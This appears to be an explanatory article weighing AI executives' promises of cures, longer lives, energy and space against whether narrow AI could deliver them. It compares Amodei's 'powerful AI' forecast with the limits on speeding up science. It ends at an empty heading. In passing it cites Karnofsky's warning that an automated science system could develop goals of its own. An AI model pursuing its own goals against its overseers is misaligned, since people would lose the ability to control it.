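# The promised benefits of superintelligence, and whether they require general AI

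## What has been promised, by whom, and on what conditions

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. Their leaders, and some philosophers, say that it would cure most diseases, lengthen human life, supply abundant clean energy and open up space. People who favor building it fast cite these benefits as reasons not to delay. Some critics think that more limited AI programs could deliver the same benefits, while others think that something other than a lack of intelligence is holding them back. The dispute is hard to settle in general terms because the speakers have promised different things by different dates, usually on certain conditions.

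Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, made the starkest recent promise. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In it, Financial Express reported, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He also said that "if we do this right" people could create an "age of miracles" and solve problems that have defeated humanity for millennia. Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. Drug makers doubted the date, and others objected to making such claims in a pitch to investors. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, quoted the biotech executive Rami Elghandour,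 who called these "insane things to say in an IPO pitch".

Amodei has made much the same forecast since 2024, but in the earlier version he qualified both the list of illnesses and the deadline. Most of those qualifications depend on what sort of AI he had in mind.

### The kinds of AI in question

A narrow AI is a system built for one task or one field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual example. A general AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do most of the intellectual work a person can do, across fields. Superintelligence goes beyond that, as defined above. Systems also differ in how they work. Tool AI returns answers or designs for people to use and does not pursue goals by itself, while an agent plans and acts over many steps to reach a goal. Both narrow and general systems can be either tools or agents. A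 company could run a very general system purely as a tool, and a narrow system that steers a laboratory robot through a long series of experiments is an agent.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he dislikes, and instead writes of "powerful AI", which he defines by six properties. First, in pure intelligence it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch. Second, it has every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and can use them to order materials, direct experiments or instruct people with more skill than the most capable humans. Third, it can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own,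 asking for clarification where a smart employee would. Fourth, it has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for itself. Fifth, the computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software slows it down. Sixth, the copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one task as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for parts of it. Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

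In the terms above, powerful AI is both general and an agent. Whether it also counts as superintelligence depends on the definition. A single copy outdoes a Nobel laureate, but millions of fast copies working together come much closer to what most writers mean by the word. Amodei expects systems at about that level. In the interview for CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* (November 2025), he said AI would become "smarter than most or all humans in most or all ways".

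The definition matters for the deadline because Amodei's 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and for the essay he assumed it would come reasonably soon. A reader who doubts that powerful AI will exist this century can accept all of the essay's medical forecasts without expecting any of the cures in that time.

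Amodei's forecast depends on a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, invents new methods and directs human staff much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. He says the most common misconception about his view is that he means a tool for analyzing data. His essay cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle, but notes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He does not compare what a general agent might achieve with what a large set of narrow tools might achieve over the same years, so his forecast cannot by itself show that the cures he predicts need general AI.

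### Disease

The essay's central medical claim is that powerful AI could increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, making in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would make in 50 to 100. Amodei derives a list of results from this claim, but warns that the list is not based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, though he says that whether a disease disappears worldwide or only in some places depends on poverty and inequality. He thinks new cancer cases and cancer deaths could both fall by 95 percent or more, with some rare and difficult cancers likely to persist. Better embryo screening could prevent most genetic disease, and a safer descendant of the gene-editing technique CRISPR might cure most of it in living people. Conditions that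 affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to be cured. He groups heart disease with diabetes, obesity and autoimmune disease in a broad prediction of improved treatment for most other ailments. He considers most of these easier than cancer, and notes that deaths from heart disease have already dropped by more than half.

He promises that Alzheimer's can be prevented, but writes that damage the disease has already done may be very difficult to reverse. He says most mental illness can probably be cured, naming depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder, but adds that he is no expert in psychiatric disease and that conditions rooted in the structure of the brain may be harder to cure.

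"Relics of the past" is a stronger claim than those in this list. If Alzheimer's becomes preventable in 2035 but not reversible, many people will still be living with it in 2036. A 95 percent fall in cancer deaths would be an enormous achievement, but at present rates it would still leave hundreds of thousands of deaths a year worldwide. The investor video reduced the essay's graded list to one phrase, which left out most of the essay's caution.

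The deadline has changed less than it seems. In 2024 Amodei wrote that his whole list might come true 7 to 12 years later, between 2031 and 2036, on what he called an aggressive AI timeline. The promise to investors, "less than a decade" from November 2026, also ends in 2036. He has kept the date of his optimistic case, but the lines to investors leave out the label "aggressive" and the starting condition. *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a January 2026 essay in which he put powerful AI perhaps one to two years away. Adding 5 to 10 years gives a similar range, 2032 to 2038, so the promise to investors holds only if the biology does not need the full ten years.

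Between the essay and the video he gave the forecast at least twice more. According to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, he wrote on X in August 2026 that it will be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years, and conceded that this may sound crazy to the public and to biologists. He repeated the forecast on September 23 when he shared the news that Claude had helped to find a molecular machine that may work as a new gene-editing mechanism. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported the claim as saying that AI could help cure most diseases. A Chinese report, Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), included a condition missing from the English headline, that the goal could become real if people can apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.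 This condition is demanding because the stages include animal studies, trials in patients and regulatory review, where the pace depends on hospitals, volunteers and public agencies as well as on software.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could cut a decade of drug-discovery work to a few weeks and that an "end of disease" may be possible within about ten years, Financial Express reported. He points to AlphaFold and the more than 200 million protein structures it has mapped, but AlphaFold is a narrow system, which makes it odd evidence for general AI. Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, has said that AI could eventually give everyone the standard of medical care that the president of the United States receives. That promise is more about access to existing medicine than about new cures, and as stated it has no deadline. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery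 Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) argues from history, noting that in 1900 infectious disease caused about a third of all deaths in the United States and doctors had no reliable cure for a bacterial infection. That history shows that medicine can advance far in a century, and that it has done so without AI.

### Aging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the oldest of the prominent promises about aging in his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease and give people an indefinite lifespan, either by stopping and reversing aging or by letting them transfer their minds to computers. He set no date, and he said the outcome would depend on the goals the system's makers gave it at the start.

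Amodei lists a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the results of his compressed century of biology. His main reason is that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 over the twentieth century, so another doubling would match the earlier trend. He grants that the earlier gain came largely from preventing early deaths, mostly of children, and that slowing aging will take different methods. He guesses that the most important missing piece is a reliable biological marker of aging, which would let researchers learn whether a treatment works without waiting decades. Once people live to 150, he writes, they may reach "escape velocity", the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year every year. Most people alive today might then live as long as they wish, though he says there is no guarantee that biology permits it.

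Amodei repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He said it did not seem crazy that humans could double lifespan with a hundred years of biology research, and that AI might bring this about within 5 to 10 years if its development goes well. That timeline can only apply to the treatments, because nobody can observe a lifespan of 150 within a decade. Even a complete success would first show up as changes in biological markers and in death rates at high ages.

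### Energy and space

The promises about energy and space come from people other than Amodei. He names energy as one of many possible uses of powerful AI but leaves it out of the five areas he discusses. He gives space exploration as an example of the "sci-fi" talk that he thinks makes people take the real benefits less seriously, and he does not expect human minds to be copied into software within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years.

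Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. A thousand days is a little under three years, so the phrase could mean the early 2030s or well beyond, and he gave no date for the achievements themselves. He was more specific in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), where he expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s and imagined that humanity might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonize space the next.

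Altman's conditions are partly technical and partly political. In the first essay he warned that without enough energy and computer chips, AI would become a scarce resource for the rich. In his account, AI will provide energy but first needs a great deal of it. In the second essay he wanted developers to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term) and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

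Hassabis combined all of these promises in a 2025 interview with *Wired*. He said that if everything goes well, AGI can cure terrible diseases, make lives longer and healthier, and find new energy sources, and that people will then travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy. He expected this to begin around 2030, though a single new reactor design or an uncrewed probe might count as a beginning. The promises about energy and space are harder to check because neither he nor Altman divided them into parts with separate difficulties, as Amodei did for disease.

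| Speaker and occasion | Promise | Time limit | Condition or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, essay, 2003 | End of disease, indefinite lifespan | None | The system has the right goals |
| Amodei, essay, 2024 | Most disease prevented or cured, lifespan of about 150 | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Everything goes right; details probably wrong |
| Altman, essay, September 2024 | Climate fixed, a space colony, all of physics | "Eventually" | Enough chips and energy |
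| Amodei, Davos, January 2025 | Lifespan doubled | 5 to 10 years | AI development goes well |
| Altman, essay, June 2025 | Abundant energy, perhaps the start of space colonization | 2030s | Alignment solved, access wide |
| Hassabis, interviews and talks | End of disease; new energy sources; travel to the stars | About a decade for disease; a start around 2030 for the rest | Everything goes well |
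| Musk, undated | Presidential standard of medical care for all | "Eventually" | None found |
| Amodei, X, August 2026 | Most human disease curable | About 5 to 10 years | May sound crazy, he concedes |
| Amodei, X, September 2026 | Most diseases cured | 5 to 10 years | AI at every stage of research and development |
| Amodei, investor video, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness gone | Under 10 years | "I think" |

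### Forecasts, conditional claims and statements to investors

A forecast with a date can be shown to be wrong. If cancer is still a common cause of death in late 2036, Amodei's sentence about relics of the past will have been wrong. A conditional claim is far safer for the person who makes it, since anyone can explain a missing cure by saying that humanity did not "do this right". In the investor video, the line about the age of miracles has that condition, while the line about the four illnesses is qualified only by "I think".

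According to Financial Express, Amodei said that doing it right requires AI companies to deal with the ways the technology could go wrong while they build useful products and lasting businesses, and that the company that handles the risks well will also be the one society trusts to deliver the benefits. Google DeepMind took a comparable position in 2025, when it said that the benefits of AGI outweigh the risks if developers take precautions. That position does not commit the company to a particular cure by a particular year, and someone could accept it while thinking that most of the medical benefits would arrive without AGI.

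Anthropic used milder language in its prospectus, the formal document that a company files before selling shares. According to CBS News, it wrote that AI could greatly accelerate biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The sentence gives no deadline and omits mental illness. Investors can sue a company over misleading statements in a prospectus, which probably explains some of the difference. The prospectus wording is better evidence than the video of what Anthropic as a company was willing to commit to.

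Anthropic also sells products in this field. Biotech and pharmaceutical firms use its Claude Science model, and it runs its own biology laboratory in San Francisco. According to Kalinic, it has bought several biotech start-ups, including a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, and announced in October 2026 that it had begun to look for drugs itself. R&D World, reporting on an Anthropic science event at which Amodei appeared, judged that the company wanted to look like a drug developer to prospective customers but was not really one. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told CBS News that Anthropic had not yet worked out how to make money from its biology work.

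These interests are a reason to discount the confident tone of November 2026, but they do not explain where the forecast came from. Amodei had published its substance two years before the listing, along with his reasoning and a list of things that could prove him wrong.

### How the speakers have qualified themselves

In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI because companies that dwell on them can come across as propagandists, and because he thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting one's own investments. He also rejected the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days, arguing that physical limits, such as the time experiments take, would still apply.

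In July 2026 he told the medical news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing the equivalent of ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He gave three causes: the models' current abilities, researchers' skill in using them, and the infrastructure around science. Only the first is a lack of intelligence in the models. A better model might help with the other two, but a laboratory can also train its staff or buy more equipment without waiting for one.

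A month later, Amodei made the concession that his critics now quote most. He wrote on X on August 15 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had said that Amodei's warnings about AI were feeding a public backlash, especially against data centers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Amodei said that his messages had been about equally balanced between risks and benefits, and that the real trouble was a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the claim that AI will cure cancer is by now "more a cliché than it is inspiring, and most people think it is deceptive", and reports his view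 that actually curing cancer would work.

Amodei withdrew the sales pitch but repeated the forecast in the same post. He also gave a personal reason for urgency, which Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* recounts. His father died of hepatitis C only a few years before the arrival of drugs that cure about 95 percent of patients. Amodei expected early signs of progress from Anthropic's own biology work within months, but wrote that he did not want to make empty promises until there was something real to report. Profile's *Кризис доверия к ИИ исправит создание лекарства от рака, заявили в Anthropic* (2026) translated that line for Russian readers. The investor video followed within three months. The molecular machine that Claude helped to find came between the post and the video, but it was a laboratory finding, and no patient had received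 a treatment from it.

Some people who replied to Amodei's post doubted that results alone would win trust. According to Constantin, an OpenAI employee pointed out that the drug industry constantly delivers medical advances yet remains one of the least trusted industries; people also look at prices, access, lobbying and who ends up with the power. Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI who sided with Amodei, had a different complaint that bears more directly on what AI can do for medicine. In a reply quoted by The Indian Express, she expressed frustration with people who "draw a straight line from smarter models" to cures.

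## What it would mean for a benefit to require general AI

The promises described so far give little idea of whether the cures, reactors and spacecraft would need general AI, partly because "require" can mean several things. Someone who claims that a cure requires general AI may mean that nobody could ever find it otherwise. They may mean that people would find it much later, or just as soon but at a much higher cost. Or they may mean only that somebody will build general AI anyway, and that it will find the cure first.

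### Four meanings of "require"

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year. With general AI, researchers will have a complete cure at the start of 2035. Without it, they will have the same cure at the start of 2050, using narrow AI and ordinary laboratory work. The research costs $10 billion either way, and governments can still stop anyone from building general AI. Only the claim about delay is true here, because the cure is possible without general AI and costs no more that way, and general AI is not inevitable. Small changes to the facts would make any one of the other claims the only true one.

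| The only true claim | Cure with general AI | Cure without general AI | Can governments stop general AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2035, for $10 billion | 2050, for $10 billion | Yes |
| Impossibility | 2035, for $10 billion | Never, at any price | Yes |
| Cost | 2035, for $10 billion | 2035, for $100 billion | Yes |
| Inevitability | 2035, for $10 billion | 2036, for $10 billion | No |

Impossibility is the hardest of these to defend, because it means that no number of people, with any narrow tools, could ever achieve the benefit. Amodei claims only that the benefits would come later without general AI, since his compressed century of biology assumes that human biologists would eventually make the same advances.

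Some opponents of general AI also accept that certain benefits would take longer without it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence and of autonomous AI that matches top experts in every field. He thinks people can get nearly everything they want from AI tools instead, but concedes that immortality and a cure for all diseases will take longer that way, which he calls "a real cost". He and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how long the delay would be and what would be worth giving up to avoid it. Aguirre does not estimate the length of the delay.

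Aguirre also considers the possibility that tools cannot provide some enormous benefit. He answers that people could wait until they know how to build general AI safely, and almost everyone would still enjoy the benefit. So even if a benefit does require general AI, that would not show that anyone should build general AI soon. People who die during the wait would miss the benefit, and they matter a great deal to the argument that delay causes deaths.

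Cost and delay are partly interchangeable, since a government that spent more on research might bring the 2050 cure forward to 2045. It is also unclear whether narrow or general AI would cost less. By Aguirre's figures, training the narrow system AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2023. But a general system can spread its cost over thousands of problems, while each narrow system needs its own data and specialists. Aguirre grants that a system made of separate, understandable parts might take more engineering work than a single huge network.

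The claim that general AI is inevitable is a forecast about companies and governments, not about biology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) come close to making it in *Superintelligence Strategy* when they write that voluntary pauses by the industry cannot change the race among governments for AI capabilities. Yet they also expect rival states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country dominance, and they describe a slow, jointly supervised route to superintelligence that humanity might choose later. States may therefore be able to stop a race that companies cannot stop by themselves. Aguirre rejects the forecast outright and calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". Even if the forecast is right, it only predicts which system will find the cure and gives nobody a reason to want general AI.

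### Counterfactual benefit

The counterfactual benefit of general AI is the part of a benefit that would not arrive by the same date without it. Suppose a cure saves *G(t)* lives in year *t* with general AI and *N(t)* without it. The counterfactual benefit is then the sum of *G(t) − N(t)* over all the years considered.

In the original example, the difference is 100,000 lives in each of the fifteen years from 2035 to 2049 and zero from 2050 on, when the cure would exist anyway, so the counterfactual benefit is 1.5 million lives. The cure will have saved 6.5 million lives by the end of the century, and crediting general AI with all of them overstates its contribution more than fourfold. The full 6.5 million would be right only if the cure were impossible without general AI. In the case where only the cost differs, the counterfactual benefit is $90 billion and no lives from this disease, though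 the money might save lives elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on what happens in the world without general AI. Medicine would keep improving there, with the help of better narrow tools. If those tools produced a drug in 2042 that halved deaths from the disease, the counterfactual benefit would fall from 1.5 million lives to 1.1 million. Amodei's compressed century compares powerful AI with human biologists working at their usual pace, so any estimate based directly on it will be too high if narrow AI speeds those biologists up. When general AI arrives matters just as much. If it arrives ten years late and the cure slips to 2045, the benefit shrinks to 500,000 lives.

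A single company's share can be smaller still. If its rivals would build general AI only one year later were it to quit, the company's work would bring the cure about one year sooner and save about 100,000 lives. The other 1.4 million lives depend on whether anyone builds general AI.

### Generality, autonomy and ability

These sums depend on a clear line between a world with general AI and a world without it. Aguirre proposes drawing that line by taking AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence" and asking three separate questions about a system.

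Aguirre counts a system's autonomy, or independence of action, as strong if the system can carry out complex, many-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify. Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but self-driving cars and image generators do not. Intelligence here means level of ability, and it is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must match them across a broad range of tasks, and Aguirre thinks GPT-4 falls short.

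Aguirre sees the worst dangers in systems where all three are strong, and his proposal to forbid AGI covers only those systems. He would still allow a highly capable general system that only answers questions, and general systems at roughly the human level. So his claim that people can have nearly everything "without AGI" does not mean that narrow AI would be enough, and some of the systems he would keep may already count as general AI in the ordinary sense. His "Tool AI" also includes some agents, as long as their makers can guarantee limits on what the agents do.

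Aguirre warns that the three properties are harder to separate in practice than on paper, because pushing one very hard tends to raise the others. It may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests deliberately training systems to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. In March 2025 he noted that companies were already shifting toward autonomous general agents, the combination he wants to prevent.

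Other writers also separate breadth from level of ability. Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google distinguish six levels of performance, from "no AI" to "superhuman", and separately classify systems as narrow or general. According to the ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?*, their examples of narrow AI include Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

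Besides superintelligence in the usual sense, Bostrom's 2014 book allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) explains that these vastly outdo people in one domain and cannot work outside it. Its examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. A system that designed drugs far better than any chemist but could do nothing else would also be a domain-specific superintelligence. A cure it produced would have required superhuman ability but not general AI.

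The boundaries of a domain are not always obvious. Erler and Müller count AlphaZero as narrow, but Aguirre counts its successor MuZero, which also learned to play games, as strong in generality.

### Hard cases

AlphaFold is the easiest system to classify. Aguirre rates it strong in intelligence but not in generality, and it takes no actions of its own, so it is a narrow tool. It is less clear how much of a benefit can be attributed to it. A predicted protein structure helps no patient until biologists decide which proteins matter and what to do with them, so people still supply the general intelligence. For some tasks, relying on people in this way may not be practical. Aguirre points out that making self-driving systems safe enough demands extensive knowledge of the real world, even though driving looks like a narrow task and fairly small systems can do it reasonably well. Monitoring patients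 in a drug trial may be similar.

A developer can build a model for protein design by taking a language model trained on all sorts of text and training it further on proteins. Whether the finished model is narrow or general depends on what it can do, not on how broad its early training was. It is a narrow tool if it only produces protein sequences, but a general model with one outstanding skill if it can still write software and summarize contracts.

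Aguirre imagines a system of this second sort, with half of the computing budget spent on general training and half on a small range of tasks. He expects it to be superhuman within that range and nearly human elsewhere, which is already close to general AI. Even with a strictly narrow version, if a company paid for the original model only because it hoped to reach general AI, the protein designs arguably depended partly on that pursuit, though they did not require it to succeed.

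**A general model that calls narrow tools** is general, because the classification should apply to the whole system. Aguirre describes current AI products as composites in which one network does the core reasoning, other networks may handle narrower jobs, and additional software lets the core search the web or run programs. If a person approves each step, the composite is a general tool. If the core model chooses the steps and carries them out, it is an agent. A small change in the surrounding software can turn one into the other, so Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous.

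When a system combines a general model with narrow tools, it can be hard to tell which part produced a benefit. One test is to replace the general model with a biologist who has the same tools. If the biologist reaches the same drug three months later, the general model saved three months. If no team of biologists could have handled the number of steps, most of the benefit came from the model's generality.

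**A system that does all of biology and nothing else** would be a domain-specific superintelligence if it were far better than the best biologists. Whether it would be narrow depends on what "all of biology" includes. A system that only answers biological questions could be narrow. But Amodei's virtual biologist also invents methods and directs staff, and a working biologist has to program, do statistics, write grant applications and deal with suppliers. A system that did this whole job could probably do a large share of other office work. Research also constantly produces tasks that nobody has trained for, and handling such tasks is part of Aguirre's definition of generality. A complete artificial biologist is therefore general, even if its maker only lets it work on cells.

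Failing at some ordinary tasks would not make an AI system narrow. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe AI ability as "jagged" and note that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". They conclude that there is no clear point at which anyone will have achieved AGI, and prefer to track particular dangerous abilities. Erler and Müller question whether a set of narrow superintelligences could stay narrow for long. They do not rule out that general AI would soon follow, as some people might expect.

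**A process that automates science** is the hardest case. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes AI that could do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. He calls it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and it could be one system or many. He chose the idea partly to avoid arguments about AGI, since he thinks something narrower could still transform the world.

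Karnofsky expects PASTA to grow out of many separate products. Developers might train some AIs to write papers and others to design and criticize blueprints or manufacturing processes. One AI could learn to judge whether a paper is original and another to find its errors. Developers could then use both to train a third to write original and correct papers. "Manager" AIs would divide the work among the rest. At some point the AIs together could do all the research work that once needed a person. He also thinks some of the AIs may pick up general human skills, such as learning from a textbook.

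No single member of such a collection has to be general, but together they can do most of the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in every field without people. Because the classification applies to the whole system, PASTA is effectively general AI, and it is also highly autonomous. It might lack skill in comedy or diplomacy, but those gaps matter little for developing a cure. They don't make it safe either, and Karnofsky warns that PASTA could end up with goals of its own. His point that AGI is unnecessary therefore gives little support to the hope of getting the benefits from tools that leave people in charge.

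The calculated benefit of general AI also depends on which systems are labeled general. Suppose PASTA delivers the cure in 2035 and nobody ever builds anything more general. The counterfactual benefit of general AI is then 1.5 million lives if PASTA counts as general AI and zero if it doesn't, even though the same patients recover in the same year in both cases.

A less complete version could more easily be called a set of narrow tools, but it might achieve far less. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, also from 2021, Karnofsky concedes that automating 99 percent of research could be very different from automating all of it. AI might propose experiments that it cannot run, or run them and then fail to get regulatory approval, and the missing 1 percent would hold up progress. Even a fully automated process might have to wait for real-world experiments to finish. He replies that fully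 automating a few activities could be enough for explosive growth, and lists developing better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. This reply supports the promises about energy and space much more than those about disease, because nothing on his list has to go through trials in patients.

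## How much more intelligence would speed up science

Karnofsky's worry about the last 1 percent of research is part of a wider question about how much faster science would go if scientists had far more intelligence to draw on and everything else stayed the same. Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labor, and Amodei proposes to treat intelligence the same way. The marginal return to intelligence in a task is how much faster or better the task goes when people or machines apply more intelligence to it and nothing else changes. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains nothing by hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

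More intelligence helps a lot when a researcher is searching for a proof, but hardly at all when they are waiting for bacteria to grow. Few people in the dispute deny this. They disagree about how much of science resembles each case, and about whether a more intelligent researcher could find a way to shorten the wait.

### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the previous one. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

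Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every day, measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only one day. The fourth limit is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behavior of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, although they all work well technically. The last limit is physical law, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information.

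Of the constraints he lists, he considers only physical laws absolute. He argues that, given time, intelligence will make it possible to get around the others. Researchers might use cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals, build instruments to collect the missing data, or help reform the clinical trial system. He therefore expects the other constraints to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so as the years pass.

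Each of these detours is also a research project subject to the same limits. Before a laboratory can replace an animal experiment with a dish of cells, someone has to show that the cells predict what happens in the animal, which takes animal experiments. Amodei's reply could therefore hold by 2060 but not by 2036. He says the key question is how fast it all happens and in what order, but gives no timetable for the separate detours.

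Some commenters on the online forum LessWrong think Amodei's essay concedes too much to these limits. One objected that he seems to assume AI will stop slightly above the level of the smartest people, when it could become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. Another doubted anyone could be sure that AI would find no way past a bottleneck after thinking about it more than civilization has thought about any topic. A third expected humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei partly anticipates these objections in a footnote, where he says AI will probably build better AI, but that this will affect science less than people imagine because other limits will take over. The commenters are right that there may be a way past a bottleneck even if no one knows of one yet, which is a reason to doubt any fixed limit on how much AI could speed up science. But we can't infer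 from this when a way past will be found, and people would have to build and test the first faster laboratories at the speed of present ones.

### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei begins his case for a compressed century of biology by estimating that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things. His examples include genome sequencing, advanced microscopes, CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, optogenetics (which makes a nerve cell fire when light shines on it) and CAR-T therapy (which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease). He believes nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from discoveries like these.

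The estimate is an informed impression, not a count. Even if it is correct, major discoveries don't account for all progress. Suppose they account for exactly half and start to arrive ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace. Total progress would then run at 5.5 times the old rate. Ten years would bring 55 years' worth, just inside Amodei's range of 50 to 100, but five years would bring only 27.5. For total progress to speed up tenfold, the everyday work would have to speed up as well. CRISPR has needed a lot of this work. Amodei mentions constant improvements since the original technique, all of them necessary for safe use in people.

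He next claims that a shortage of talent limits the rate of major discoveries. He points out that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many successful projects were small or began as afterthoughts, so money alone does not explain them. Scientists could also often have made the discoveries years earlier. They had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

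Each of these facts has other explanations. Scientists who make one great discovery attract money, equipment and gifted students, which makes a second discovery easier. When researchers first found CRISPR in 1987, it was an unexplained pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. They recognized it as part of an immune system only in the 2000s, after other laboratories had sequenced enough viruses to show that the bacteria were storing pieces of viral DNA. A genius in 1990 would not have had those sequences, so greater intelligence could have saved some of the 25 years but probably not most of them. Amodei also mentions that a lack of support from other scientists delayed promising work, including the research behind mRNA vaccines. That was a failure of institutions, and even a million brilliant AI biologists would need someone to pay for their experiments.

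If talent were the main limit, more researchers should also have brought more progress. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips has grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reports that the same study found the productivity of medical research has been falling since at least the 1980s. These figures make it unlikely that ten times as many researchers would produce ten times as much progress. They are weaker evidence against Amodei, who wants more researchers of exceptional ability, not just more researchers. And if discoveries keep getting harder, medicine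 may need many more researchers just to maintain its present pace.

Amodei also believes that many major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of each other, so AI systems could pursue them all at once. He thinks scientists who were better at making connections could make hundreds of them. But some items on his list depend on others. CRISPR and mRNA vaccines both relied on earlier advances in sequencing, because a scientist needs to know a gene's sequence to change it with CRISPR, and the designers of an mRNA vaccine start from the genome of the virus. If a century of biology would normally bring a hundred major discoveries, many of the later ones will need tools that do not exist at the start.

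The remaining premise is that AI can act as a virtual biologist, directing experiments as well as analyzing data. Without it, the argument would fail, since data analysis takes up only part of a biologist's time. But having an AI direct an experiment does not make it shorter. The technician still works at human speed, on cells that divide at their usual rate. Mukunda argues that AI is strongest where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, and that curing cancer is different because living systems can take years to respond. He grants that intelligence might improve the share of experiments that succeed. Amodei makes the same point more hopefully in a footnote, suggesting that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and so narrow down the second.

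These premises give good reason to expect faster biology, but Amodei guesses the tenfold speedup rather than calculating it from them. Someone who accepted a weaker version of each premise could arrive at a speedup of three or four times.

### The bottleneck bound

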